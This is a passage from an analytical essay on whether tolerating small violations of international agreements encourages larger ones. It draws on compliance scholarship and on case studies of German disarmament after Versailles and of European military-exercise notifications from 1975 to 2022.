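Downs calls the depth measure "admittedly crude". It records what changed rather than what the agreement required, so an ambitious treaty that everyone ignored counts as shallow. Changes in technology and prices also affect the score. The correlation mainly shows that governments attach penalties to agreements that change a lot, not that the penalties produce compliance. A better test would compare deep agreements that have penalties with otherwise similar ones that don't, but Downs found too few deep agreements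 without penalties. He does point out that states often broke fishing agreements with ambitious rules and weak enforcement.

The same data bear on whether governments should begin with soft commitments and tighten them later. Chayes and Chayes favour this approach, and their leading example is ozone protection. A 1985 convention required little beyond cooperation on research and policy. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required a 50% cut in CFC consumption, and by 1990 the parties had agreed to phase out the chemicals. Downs and his co-authors reply that the protocol was shallower than it looks, citing economists who found that it mostly required cuts that polluters were already willing to make.

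Among the 50 agreements, Downs identified 14 soft ones, which began with nearly universal membership, mild obligations and no coercion, and seven strict ones, which began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement. The median strict agreement was 53% deeper than the median soft one, and nearly a third of the soft agreements seemed to have achieved nothing. The strict agreements also expanded their membership by an average of 308%.

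These figures are evidence against the hope that soft commitments will reliably harden. But strict agreements probably screened for founders who were keener on their goals from the start. The comparison controlled for the agreements' size, but that doesn't remove this difference.

### Arms control and oil tankers

Chayes and Chayes argue that even security treaties survive considerable cheating. American presidents sent Congress long lists of alleged Soviet violations but made no serious move to leave the treaties. Chayes and Chayes contend that American leaders tolerated marginal breaches because the treaties still prevented the Soviet Union from shifting the strategic balance.

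Downs and colleagues answer that many of these treaties required little. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing numbers and allowed more missiles on submarines. The second, SALT II, required real cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Later treaties required deeper cuts, first to missiles and conventional forces in Europe and then to strategic arsenals, with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that these look like counterexamples, but add that the Soviet political system collapsed around the same time, so it is hard to say what Moscow would have done without the treaties.

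Their best example of deliberate cheating is the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships between the world wars. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed close to 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than Japan had announced. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics discouraged a response to those it knew about or suspected. Neither ambiguity nor incapacity can explain these breaches. The cheating continued, as the impunity claim predicts. But without a comparable treaty whose members punished violators, we cannot tell how much the weak response contributed.

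Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but the limits were difficult to monitor and captains often ignored them. New rules then required equipment that kept oil and ballast water apart, and compliance rose to nearly 100%. Chayes and Chayes emphasize that inspectors could easily check the equipment. Downs and his co-authors point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. Verification and penalties improved at the same time, so the case cannot show which mattered more.

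### What happens after detection

Long before this debate, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a state only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He developed the point a year later in "After Detection—What?" *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) quotes his warning that a state may cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

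Iklé distinguished between restoring the military balance and punishing the violator. If the injured state only rearms until it is back where it would have been without the treaty, the cheat's position is, in Iklé's words, "heads you lose, tails we're even", and it has little to lose by cheating.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose that undetected cheating is worth 10 points and that inspectors catch 90% of cheats. If the others merely restore the balance, cheating still gains 1 point on average. A penalty of just over 1.1 points would remove that gain. If inspectors catch only half of all cheats, the penalty must exceed 10 points. In general, it must be larger than

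gain × (chance of escaping detection ÷ chance of detection)

Iklé doubted that governments would impose such penalties. He thought people around the world would soon forget a violation, and the injured state may have other plans that matter more to it than punishing a breach that has already happened. To make a credible threat, that state would have to spend more on defence and risk an arms race. If Iklé was right, governments tolerate breaches partly because punishing them would also harm their own interests, whether or not they consider the breaches important.

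Forty years after Iklé wrote, Roberts found a mixed record. States had cheated in every decade, sometimes egregiously, and some had signed treaties intending to cheat. Yet the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures in that time, so the cheating had not stopped it from making new agreements. Roberts also noticed that states take little interest in breaches that don't endanger them. Middle Eastern governments did little about North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments did little about Iraq's. This is a problem for those who want early breaches punished as a warning, because a low-stakes breach by definition does little direct harm to anyone.

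### When conceding makes sense

The usual argument against letting a challenge pass is that others will see weakness and issue their own challenges. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, showed that this argument can be wrong when resistance uses up resources a state will need later.

In his model, a central power demands payment from two others, and each in turn decides whether to pay or refuse. The central power may be strong or weak, and only it knows which. Suppose each payment is worth 15 points and a fight costs each side 10. A strong power that fights gets its 15 points and comes out 5 ahead, while a weak one gets no payment and loses 10. Suppose also that a first fight halves what a strong power can win in a second.

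If a strong power fights the first challenger, fighting the second would gain it only 7.5 points and lose it 10. The second challenger knows the power would not fight, so it refuses to pay. If the strong power concedes to the first challenger instead, it stays strong enough for fighting the second to be worthwhile. A second challenger that sees a 70% chance that the power is strong expects to lose 17.5 points on average by refusing, so it pays the 15. A weak power also concedes to the first challenger, so conceding doesn't reveal its weakness.

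Treisman argues that such selective concessions slowed the break-up of the British Empire, while Philip IV's attempts to build a reputation by fighting sped up Spain's decline. He also argues that strong states sometimes concede when little is at stake or when fighting is very costly, so "appeasing in one context does not imply one will appease in others". Onlookers who see a small breach go unpunished should not assume that a large one would too.

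His result is a limited defence of tolerance. The first challenger refuses to pay because it expects a concession, so the policy does encourage that breach. The argument also requires that resisting would weaken the state that resists. It could justify overlooking a minor treaty violation to avoid a war, but it is a much weaker justification for declining to issue a public rebuke.

### Publicity can spread the damage

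Punishing a breach usually means telling others about it, which can itself do harm. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), describe two ways publicity can lead to further violations. The first is pessimism. States that discover many others are cheating may conclude that the rule matters less than they had thought and that breaking it will damage their standing less. Research on tax and alcohol laws has found that people can become more likely to break a rule when they learn how many others do.

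The second is threat. A state that learns its neighbour is building a nuclear weapon may want one for protection. Unlike pessimism, which can follow from any breach, however small, this reaction requires a breach that endangers someone, so it is more likely with weapons than with missing paperwork.

Carnegie and Carson used declassified documents to examine how American leaders handled intelligence about other countries' nuclear programs. The leaders tended to hide a violation when they thought it was irreversible and that news of it would prompt other states to follow. Otherwise they shared the information to reassure other states and organize punishment. This is good evidence that officials feared imitation, but weaker evidence that publicity would have caused it, because we can't observe how other states would have reacted to the violations that were kept secret.

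In both of these mechanisms, the knowledge that someone cheated can do harm by itself. This complicates the imitation claim, because campaigners worry about onlookers seeing a violator go unpunished. Exposing a breach is probably safest when doing so is likely to end it. But Carnegie and Carson warn that frequent concealment can also undermine confidence that anyone is enforcing the rules.

### Two kinds of reputation

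When a breach goes unpunished, the violator may lose its reputation for keeping agreements, and the party that lets the breach pass may lose its reputation for resolve, meaning its willingness to bear costs to resist. The screening claim is about the first loss, while the impunity and imitation claims depend largely on the second. The two reputations can also conflict. Treisman cites a model by Sartori in which a state sometimes gives way to an adversary to preserve its reputation for honesty.

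Von Stein disagrees with Simmons and Hopkins about how much a state's promise reveals about its later conduct. Both sides studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, under which governments promise not to restrict payments for current transactions such as imports. Von Stein used a statistical model that allowed for unobserved differences between governments that signed up and those that did not. She found that the legal commitment had little effect beyond the conditions that led governments to make it. Simmons and Hopkins compared signatories with similar non-signatories and still found an effect. Their method can match governments only on characteristics that researchers have measured, while von Stein's relies on assumptions about unmeasured ones. Neither side tested whether governments that broke a small promise went on to break a larger one.

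Research on resolve has also produced conflicting results. Treisman (2004) called the evidence that states look irresolute after failing to fight "sketchy". Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) examined crises before the First World War and argued that adversaries rarely get a reputation for weakness, because leaders tend to attribute an opponent's retreat to circumstances and expect a tougher response next time. Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), studied German views of Britain and France before the Second World War and the Cold War crises over Berlin and Cuba. He found that leaders judged threats by the other side's current power and interests, not by whether it had kept its word.

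Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo countered in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that case studies of crises miss the main effect of a reputation for resolve, which is to prevent crises from starting. Their statistical analysis of military disputes found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face later challenges, which supports the idea that onlookers learn from concessions. But weakness may both lead a country to back down and attract the next challenge, so the result depends on how well the analysis controls for power. The analysis also concerns military confrontations, where backing down is public and the stakes are high, so onlookers can learn much more from it than from a government's decision to overlook a late report.

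## German disarmament after Versailles, 1919–1936

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in 1919 after losing the First World War, limited the German army to 100,000 volunteers. It banned Germany from having an air force, tanks, submarines or a General Staff, the body that had planned its wars. It also barred German troops and fortifications from the Rhineland, the region along Germany's western border. Germany broke these rules on a small scale throughout the 1920s, mostly with the Allies' knowledge, and on a huge scale under Hitler. People who argue that small unpunished violations lead to large ones cite this case more than any other.

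German disarmament is an awkward test of a claim about low-stakes promises, since the treaty's military limits were severe and Germany accepted them only because the Allies threatened to resume the war. But some of Germany's duties were small, such as handing over production statistics, and most of the early breaches did little direct harm.

### Inspectors without powers

Three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control checked the German army, navy and air force. The articles reproduced in the US State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control* let them go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked, at German expense. They also required the German government to tell the commissions where it kept its weapons and which factories made them, and to surrender or destroy the surplus under their supervision. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the US arms control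 agency, reports that the military commission had 337 officers and about 700 other ranks to cover the whole country.

The inspectors struggled to decide what counted as war material. One British general asked whether a field kitchen did, and another admitted that factories made sporting and military rifles on almost the same machines. German liaison officers sometimes failed to turn up, which gave factories an excuse to keep the inspectors out. The inspectors could report such obstruction to the Allied governments but could not punish it.

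Even so, by 1923 the Allies had destroyed more weapons than Germany had owned when the war began. Burns and Urquidi conclude from research on captured German documents that the inspectors missed no significant violation, though they concede that violators may not leave a written record. The main problem was therefore what to do after detecting a violation, a question Iklé later raised.

### Pressure and evasion, 1920–1926

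Most of the early complaints were about lateness. Germany missed the March 1920 deadline for shrinking its army and was slow to disband the armed paramilitary groups that had formed after the war. At a conference in San Remo that April, the British and Italian prime ministers argued that the German government was willing but unable to comply, while the French premier thought Germany was cheating. The managerial and enforcement schools would have much the same argument seventy years later. In June, a French-led military committee drafted a statement accusing Germany of "bad faith", and the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, had the phrase changed to a lack of goodwill.

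The Allies sometimes punished Germany for violations or threatened to. When German troops entered the demilitarized zone in 1920 to put down a revolt, France occupied Frankfurt and four other towns. In May 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, over disarmament and unpaid reparations. Germany gave in, and by August it had finished destroying the weapons on the Allies' list, closed or converted its military schools and abolished conscription.

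Meanwhile, the army was starting projects abroad. Its commander, Hans von Seeckt, wrote in 1922 that even the German government must have no official knowledge of the army's dealings with the Soviet Union, although leading ministers generally knew something about them. In March 1922 the army signed a preliminary contract with the aircraft maker Junkers to build planes there. About 120 fighter pilots had trained by 1933 at an airfield founded at Lipetsk in 1924, and a tank school opened near Kazan in 1929. A poison gas factory near Samara failed and closed in 1925. Allied tolerance can't easily explain the army's decision to begin this work, because the Allies were still issuing ultimatums when the army made it.

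In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. This was the harshest penalty of the period, and Germany evaded the disarmament clauses more after it. Germany refused to work with French and Belgian inspectors, so inspections almost stopped until September 1924. Burns and Urquidi date the army's systematic efforts to evade the treaty from the occupation. The episode suggests that a severe response can provoke further breaches, but it is not a clean test of the impunity claim because France and Belgium were punishing unpaid debts rather than hidden weapons.

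A milder penalty seems to have worked better. In late 1924 the inspectors made almost 800 visits and found that Germany had revived the General Staff under another name, was training short-term recruits and still had surplus weapons. The Allies therefore refused to withdraw their troops from the area around Cologne in January 1925, the date set by the treaty, and in June they gave Germany a list of thirteen violations. By autumn the arms manufacturer Krupp was demolishing its gun-making plants, and the same French-led committee credited Germany with "genuine efforts" to disarm.

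The last Allied troops left the Cologne area in January 1926, before Germany had resolved every complaint. By October, short-term recruitment and arms exports were back on the Allies' list of complaints. This is some of the better evidence for the impunity claim in this case, since the breaches returned once the Allies had given up their leverage. However, the Locarno treaties of 1925, in which Germany voluntarily promised to keep the Rhineland demilitarized, had also improved relations, which may explain some of the cooperation.

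### After the inspectors left

Britain was impatient to end military control, and the last inspectors left on 31 January 1927. Burns and Urquidi say that a dispute over fortifications on Germany's eastern border remained unresolved, but the U.S. State Department notes record an agreement on them signed that day. The Allies knew that Germany was not fully complying, because the projects in the Soviet Union had become public in 1926. Less than a month after the inspectors left, General Wilhelm Heye told the German cabinet that the army's illegal stocks included about 350,000 rifles, 12,000 machine guns and 675 artillery pieces. The army had enough ammunition for one day of battle.

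The League of Nations took over supervision but never carried out an inspection, which makes this period a rough test of the impunity claim. If German leaders had taken the inspectors' withdrawal as permission to cheat, illegal rearmament should have accelerated. The historian Berenice Carroll studied the army's mobilization plans and ordnance reports and found no significant increase after the inspectors left, according to Burns and Urquidi. She suggested this was because Germany still risked detection and sanctions, its governments did not want to endanger their foreign policy, and many Germans approved of disarmament on moral or political grounds. Money was also short, especially after 1929. Tolerance may still have made officers bolder, but not enough to overcome these restraints.

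British officials knew a great deal about the remaining violations. In January 1930 the head of the British General Staff, General Milne, described eight kinds and reported an estimate that the German army had trained about 7,000 men beyond the legal limit the previous year. He did not think it threatened the peace of Europe. Two years later the British military attaché in Berlin, Colonel Marshall-Cornwall, reported that German units were practising with dummy antitank guns. Only the barrels and a few other parts were wooden, and he thought soldiers could fit real barrels within hours.

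Marshall-Cornwall considered these breaches defensive and blamed them partly on the treaty, writing that "petty restrictions engender petty evasions". But he wondered whether they were "the thin end of the wedge", and campaigners now make a similar argument about AI companies.

### From hidden breaches to open ones

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. The table compares Germany's forces shortly before that with what followed, using figures that Burns and Urquidi collected.

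| | Treaty limit | About 1931 | Under Hitler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 100,000 men | About 100,000 | About 170,000 by late summer 1934, with a target of 550,000 announced in March 1935 |
| Military aircraft | None | 70 | 276 in 1934, by a British estimate |
| Tanks | None | 10 | 105 delivered by Krupp in 1933 and 1934 |
| Submarines | None | None, though German firms had designed prototypes abroad | 12 authorized in early 1935 |

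The change was more gradual than the table suggests. The defence ministry had ordered the first small increase in 1932, and the army grew little in Hitler's first year. In late 1933 Hitler decided to build an army of 300,000 men in 21 divisions. Army planners had used the same figures for wartime mobilization since 1925, so his first target came partly from their plans. His decisive change was to make this planned wartime force the peacetime army, and then to expand well beyond it.

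France and Britain knew about much of Germany's violation of the treaty as it happened. In August 1933 France sent Britain a dossier on the violations and asked for comments. The British War Office agreed with about 90% of the evidence, but the foreign secretary, John Simon, put off replying for months. Britain was trying to negotiate a general disarmament treaty that would legalize some of Germany's weapons, and ministers feared that an accusation would wreck the talks. They also said that much of their evidence came from secret sources and could not be used in public. In January 1934 the Foreign Office warned France that taking its case to the League would cause "a direct conflict between our two countries", and France apparently dropped the matter.

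On 9 March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force, and a week later he reintroduced conscription. In April the League's Council condemned Germany with no votes against, according to the U.S. State Department's *Effectives and cadres of the German Army*. Germany replied that the Council's members had no right to judge it.

Two months later, Britain signed the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, even though it had helped draft the condemnation. The agreement allowed Germany a fleet 35% as large as Britain's and legalized two battleships and twelve submarines that Hitler had already approved. British leaders hoped to limit a fleet they expected Germany to build anyway, but in effect they rewarded a violation.

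On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, breaking both the Versailles and Locarno treaties. France took no military action, although in 1920 it had occupied five towns in response to a much less threatening entry into the zone. The French had counted part-time members of Nazi organizations as trained soldiers, so their leaders did not realize how much stronger the French army was. Britain did not want to fight over German troops moving into German territory.

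### Would firmer enforcement have stopped Hitler?

Winston Churchill argued in *The Gathering Storm* (1948) that the Allies could have prevented German rearmament without bloodshed until at least 1934. He was defending his own record, since he had campaigned for a firmer policy, but the balance of forces supports him. In 1929 France had over 350,000 soldiers in Europe alone. The Allies could probably have stopped the later breaches by force, but this does not show that their tolerance in the 1920s caused those breaches.

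Ian Kershaw's *Hitler, 1889–1936: Hubris* (1998) makes a stronger case that Hitler learned from success, describing how the Rhineland triumph strengthened Hitler's belief in his own infallibility. Gerhard Weinberg stresses in *The Foreign Policy of Hitler's Germany* (1970) that Hitler had set out to conquer territory in eastern Europe, which he could not do with 100,000 men. These views are compatible, because Hitler could have intended to rearm from the beginning and still have moved faster, or taken greater risks, because nobody stopped him.

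The timing of Hitler's moves suggests that he took the threat of punishment seriously, even after fifteen years of tolerated breaches. The League had governed the Saar, a coal-mining region on the French border, since the war, and Germany would regain it if the region's people voted to return. E. M. Robertson, whose study Burns and Urquidi cite, argued that Hitler avoided flagrant violations before the Saar's return because he feared that France would seize the region. Germany recovered the Saar on 1 March 1935, and Hitler announced his air force eight days later.

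The change of government also weakens the link between the small and large breaches. The ministers who tolerated or supported secret rearmament in the 1920s were not the ones who repudiated the treaty. But many of the officers stayed, and the army had been evading the limits from the start. Its record was a useful warning about the army, even if it revealed little about what Hitler would do. The CIA's *Long Term Deception* similarly argues that a British intelligence analyst assessing German airpower in 1938 should have looked at evidence from before Hitler took power.

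Resentment of the treaty may have caused both the breaches and the tolerance of them. According to U.S. State Department notes, the Allies had told Germany in 1919 that its disarmament was also one of the "first steps" towards a general reduction of armaments. When that reduction did not follow, Germans felt justified in rearming and many British people felt uneasy about stopping them. Disagreement among the Allies also undermined German disarmament. Burns and Urquidi think either British accommodation or French compulsion might have worked if the Allies had applied it consistently.

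Early breaches did make later ones easier in one practical way. The navy modeled later submarines on boats that German designers had developed in Spain and Finland, and the air force gained experienced pilots from the training at Lipetsk. Stopping this work could have slowed Hitler's rearmament even if nobody in Germany had drawn any lesson from the Allies' inaction.

### What German leaders said about it

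The best-known early record of Hitler's thinking suggests that tolerance in the 1920s did not encourage him to rearm. According to notes by General Curt Liebmann, Hitler told military commanders four days after taking office that the build-up would be the most dangerous period, and that if France had real statesmen, it would attack before Germany was ready.

In November 1939 Hitler told his commanders that many people had predicted disaster when he left the League, rearmed and sent troops into the Rhineland, according to the Nuremberg trial transcript published by PHDN (1945). His propaganda minister, Goebbels (1940), mocked Germany's enemies because they complained about conscription and the Rhineland but "did nothing". Both men were boasting after the event, and the foreign failures to act that they listed began in 1933. Neither mentioned the hidden rifles, the paramilitary groups or the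 inspectors' departure.

The closest match to the impunity claim is a speech Hitler gave to his generals in August 1939, shortly before the invasion of Poland. He called their enemies "little worms" and said he had seen them at Munich, where Britain and France had agreed the year before to let him take part of Czechoslovakia. But he spent much of the speech on practical reasons why Britain and France could do little to help Poland.

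## Notice of military exercises in Europe, from Helsinki in 1975 to Ukraine in 2022

In August 1975, in Helsinki, the United States, Canada and 33 European states promised to notify one another of their largest military exercises. This was a much smaller commitment than the severe limits the Treaty of Versailles had forced on a defeated Germany. They made it at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which included both sides of the Cold War and the neutral states. According to the CSCE's successor, the OSCE, the measures responded to fears that an army could use a big exercise to launch a surprise attack. Warsaw Pact exercises had preceded the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

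### The Helsinki terms

Under the CSCE's *Final Act* (1975), states agreed to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead, giving the purpose, area, dates and number of troops. The Soviet Union had to do so only for exercises within 250 km of its European borders. Each host decided whether to invite observers or announce smaller exercises.

The Final Act says the duty to give notice rests "upon a voluntary basis". Soviet negotiators had insisted on this. Lachowski (2004), in *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe*, calls their insistence odd, since nothing in the Final Act was legally binding. The Western allies were also cautious, and proposed only measures that would not interfere with their plans for reinforcing Europe in a war.

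The best early count comes from NATO's *Draft Study on Confidence Building Measures* (1979), which covers the first three and a half years.

| | NATO | Warsaw Pact |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises above 25,000 troops that the host announced | 13 of 13 | 9 of 9 |
| Of these, exercises to which the host invited observers | 9 | 5 |
| Smaller exercises announced voluntarily | 15 | 2 |

NATO and the Warsaw Pact both gave every required notification, and they differed mostly in what they did beyond that. Hungary announced both of the smaller Warsaw Pact exercises, one a day ahead and the other on the day it began. Observers at Warsaw Pact exercises often had only a few hours and watched staged demonstrations. This account comes from a NATO study of its rivals, but the study was confidential and found that they had given every required notification, so it was probably not just propaganda.

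American officials suspected that some Soviet compliance was for show. In a cable released decades later, the US State Department (2014) noted that the first two exercises Moscow announced could have been well below the 25,000-troop threshold. If so, the Soviet Union may have announced them to improve its record. That would be an example of the pooling problem, since a government that wants to look reliable has good reason to send a few unnecessary notices.

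American officials also looked for loopholes. According to Unredacted (2014), they hoped to avoid announcing Reforger, a regular deployment of American troops to Europe, by calling it a "movement" instead of a "maneuver", because states could choose whether to announce movements. Trying to get around a small promise was therefore weak evidence about which side would keep a large one.

### Poland and Zapad-81

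In 1980 strikes in Poland gave rise to Solidarity, an independent trade union that the Soviet leadership wanted the Polish government to suppress. Notices of exercises were no harder to send than before, but Moscow now had more to gain by withholding information, because it could put pressure on the Poles by leaving them unsure whether it would invade.

The Warsaw Pact's notices got worse. In September 1980 about 40,000 of its troops exercised in East Germany, and according to NATO (1980) the announcement did not give exact dates. In spring 1981 four Warsaw Pact armies held the Soyuz-81 exercise in Poland without giving notice, on the grounds that it involved no more than 25,000 troops.

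The best-known dispute concerned Zapad-81 ("West-81"), held in the western Soviet Union in September 1981. The Soviet government announced it exactly 21 days ahead but left out the number of troops and the types of units. Western diplomats in Moscow asked for the missing details but did not get them, according to NATO's *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1981). Lachowski puts the exercise at about 100,000 troops and notes that the notice named an area about as large as Poland. He concludes that the Helsinki measures had almost no effect on Soviet behaviour towards Poland.

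At the height of the crisis, the Soviet Union still gave notice by the deadline but withheld the part that would have told its neighbours the most. It complied only in part, which was worse than its perfect record of 1975–1979 would have suggested.

### A tolerated breach and a stronger agreement

The American response was slow and carried no penalty. In a January 1984 report to Congress, the administration found that the Soviet Union had violated a political commitment by giving inadequate notice of Zapad-81 (Reagan Library, 1984). A conference to negotiate stronger measures had opened in Stockholm six days earlier, and the United States stayed in the talks. In February 1985 Reagan told Congress that Moscow had not explained or corrected the violations on the 1984 list to his satisfaction, and in the same message he looked ahead to new arms talks in March (Reagan Library, 1985).

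Meanwhile, Warsaw Pact governments had stopped inviting NATO observers to their major exercises. A British minister told Parliament that the last invitation had been in 1979 (Hansard, 1984). Britain's defence ministry had sent three observers in all since Helsinki.

In September 1986 the Soviet Union and the other 34 states adopted the Stockholm Document, which made notice obligatory and nearly halved the threshold. If impunity led to worse breaches, Soviet conduct should have deteriorated further instead. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, NATO accepted a higher threshold than it wanted in the final bargaining over numbers, though its military advisers did not think this would matter much in practice. The table, based on Lachowski, shows how the rules tightened, including in the Vienna Document. That document replaced the Stockholm rules in 1990, and the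 states have revised it several times.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice required | Above 25,000 troops | From 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | From 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Days ahead | 21 | 42 | 42 |
| Observers required | Never | From 17,000 troops | From 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in each state | The same, plus visits to check military data |

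Under the Stockholm rules, a state that received an inspection request had to answer within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36. It could refuse only in circumstances beyond its control.

The weaknesses of the Helsinki measures helped make the case for binding ones, much as Wildeford expects failed voluntary pledges to lead to regulation. But the Soviet leadership also changed when Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. The Soviet Union still held a joint exercise with Czechoslovakia without observers that May, and another with East Germany in July, according to Hansard (1985). The breakthrough came in August 1986, when the chief of the Soviet General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, went to Stockholm to accept inspections on Soviet soil.

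Compliance then improved markedly. The Warsaw Pact announced nine exercises in the first three and a half years after Helsinki and 25 in 1987 alone, though some of the increase came from the lower threshold for notice. Lachowski finds no major breaches between the Stockholm agreement and the end of the Cold War. Zapad-81 was a poor predictor of Soviet conduct five years later, because the Soviet leaders and their aims had changed.

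### Did inspections ease the larger treaties?

American officers carried out the first inspection near Minsk in late August 1987. By the end of the year British inspectors had visited East Germany, and Soviet inspectors had visited Turkey and West Germany. In December the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of missiles. Russia later broke the treaty. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in November 1990, limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, with similar limits on artillery, armoured vehicles, aircraft and attack helicopters.

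Starting small appears to have worked in this sequence. Soviet officers had resisted foreign inspectors for decades, and the Minsk visit showed them they could host a team without disaster. Both later treaties relied on inspections, and by then the two sides had some practice running them.

The timing also fits a simpler explanation, that Gorbachev wanted all of these agreements and would have pursued the larger ones anyway. In January 1986, eight months before the Stockholm agreement, he accepted on-site inspection as part of a plan to abolish nuclear weapons. His demand for limits on American missile defence research was a major obstacle to the INF Treaty, but he dropped it in February 1987, before anyone had inspected anything under the Stockholm rules. Experience near Minsk can also hardly explain why the treaty's inspections went so much further than a two-day visit to an exercise. The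 treaty let each side station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years.

The case that the exercise measures led to the CFE Treaty is weaker still. Gorbachev announced in December 1988 that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops, and the communist governments of eastern Europe fell the following year. Lachowski says the exercise measures may have been a catalyst but attributes the treaty to these political changes.

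Soviet conduct during the CFE talks is also a reason not to read too much into a record of keeping small promises. Announcing exercises, as the Stockholm rules required, was far easier for the Soviet army than scrapping thousands of tanks. The Soviet Union kept the Stockholm rules, but during the talks it moved large numbers of heavy weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty's limits would not apply. This broke no promise, because the Soviet Union had not yet signed the treaty, but it defeated some of the treaty's purpose.

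### Lapses that others let pass

After the Soviet Union broke up, many of the new states struggled to supply all the information the Vienna Document required. Other participating states usually blamed inexperience or lack of money and, in Lachowski's words, "let pass" the lapses. Chayes and Chayes recommend much the same response, and it was often reasonable. Leniency was harder to defend when Uzbekistan turned away American inspectors in March 2000. The inspectors wanted to see a possible military exercise, and one of Uzbekistan's excuses for refusing them was that an exercise was taking up its resources.

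Russia's record over Chechnya is evidence against the claim that impunity encourages further breaches. When Russia sent troops into the breakaway republic in December 1994, it gave no notice of the concentration of forces. Russian officials argued that the rules did not apply to a domestic crisis and that journalists were covering the war anyway. Other governments rejected both arguments but imposed no penalty for the missing notice, and Russia eventually conceded that the rules were relevant. In the second Chechen war, in 1999, it reported its troop concentration and later supplied numbers. In June 2000 it let observers from 22 states visit two of its divisions, one of them in Chechnya. Russia's compliance with this rule had thus improved after an unpunished breach, although the information it gave was incomplete and it fought both wars with great brutality.

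In June 1999, before the second Chechen war began, Russia seems to have evaded the notice rules for an ordinary exercise. Zapad-99 simulated a NATO attack on Belarus and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, and reportedly involved up to 50,000 troops. When Germany asked for an explanation, Russia replied that the exercise had not reached the level that required notice.

The United States also set aside rules it normally followed when information about its forces became militarily valuable. During the Kosovo war that spring, Russian inspectors in Macedonia complained that they could not enter areas where American forces were stationed. The American command feared that Russia would pass what it learned to Yugoslavia, which NATO was bombing. German officials found this argument unconvincing, and Germany and Britain let their own commanders brief the Russians.

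### Exercises below the threshold

The CFE Treaty began to fail before the Vienna Document did. The parties agreed in 1999 to adapt it to a Europe without the Warsaw Pact, but NATO members refused to ratify the new version until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in December 2007. The following July it held an exercise near Georgia with a declared strength of about 8,000 troops, just under the 9,000 at which the Vienna Document required advance notice. Some of those forces were still nearby when Russia and Georgia went to war in August.

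From 2013 the Russian defence ministry revived large snap exercises. Because these test whether troops can deploy without warning, the Vienna Document exempts them from its requirement of 42 days' notice. If a snap exercise is large enough, the state must still announce it when it begins, but need not invite observers unless it lasts more than 72 hours. On 26 February 2014 Vladimir Putin ordered a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. The next day armed men seized the parliament in Crimea. Ukraine used the Vienna Document to invite military observers from other states, but armed men stopped them at the edge of the peninsula.

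Russia also kept the declared size of its exercises low. For Zapad-2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than the number that would have required them to invite observers. Western estimates ranged from about 40,000 to 100,000. The rules count troops under a single operational command, so a government can stay below a threshold by describing one large exercise as several separate ones. Belarus invited observers from seven countries, but they could see only the part of the exercise in Belarus.

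Western governments were partly responsible for the loophole. When eastern European and neutral states pressed for lower thresholds in the early 1990s, NATO members objected that these would interfere with daily training. France, Germany and Poland proposed a limit of 5,000 troops in 1997, without success. Most Western governments wanted tighter rules only after 2014, and by then Russia would not agree to them.

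In spring 2021 Russia massed more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine. Under the Vienna Document, a state can ask another to explain unusual military activity, with a reply due within 48 hours, and can then call a meeting about it. Ukraine used this procedure in April, and Russia did not attend the meeting. In February 2022 Russian troops were also in Belarus, for an exercise that Russia's defence ministry had described as too small to require notice. Ukraine used the procedure again on 11 February, and Russia did not answer in time or attend the meeting. Russia invaded on 24 February, and some of the troops in Belarus headed for Kyiv.

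### Was evasion a useful warning?

Russia's record gave other governments good reason not to rely on its notices. By 2017, a declared figure just below a threshold was clearly not a trustworthy count. The screening claim holds in that limited sense, and it supported NATO's existing practice of counting Russian forces by satellite and other means.

The record was much less useful for predicting an attack. Russia evaded scrutiny of Zapad-2017 and then sent its troops home, despite widespread fears that it would leave some in Belarus. It held many snap exercises after 2013, and few had anything to do with an invasion. It ignored Ukraine's request in April 2021 but did not attack until ten months later. When a government evades the rules most of the time, another evasion is weak evidence that it is about to attack.

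Even an answer would not have been reassuring. In June 1991, when the Yugoslav army moved against Slovenia and Croatia, Austria and Italy invoked the same procedure. Yugoslavia replied within the required 48 hours, but the fighting continued. In 2022, the size and position of the Russian force were better evidence, as were its field hospitals and blood supplies, which an ordinary exercise would not need. American and British officials used such evidence to warn publicly of an invasion, but several other governments that knew about the build-up doubted that Putin would attack.

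### Did tolerance change Russian choices?

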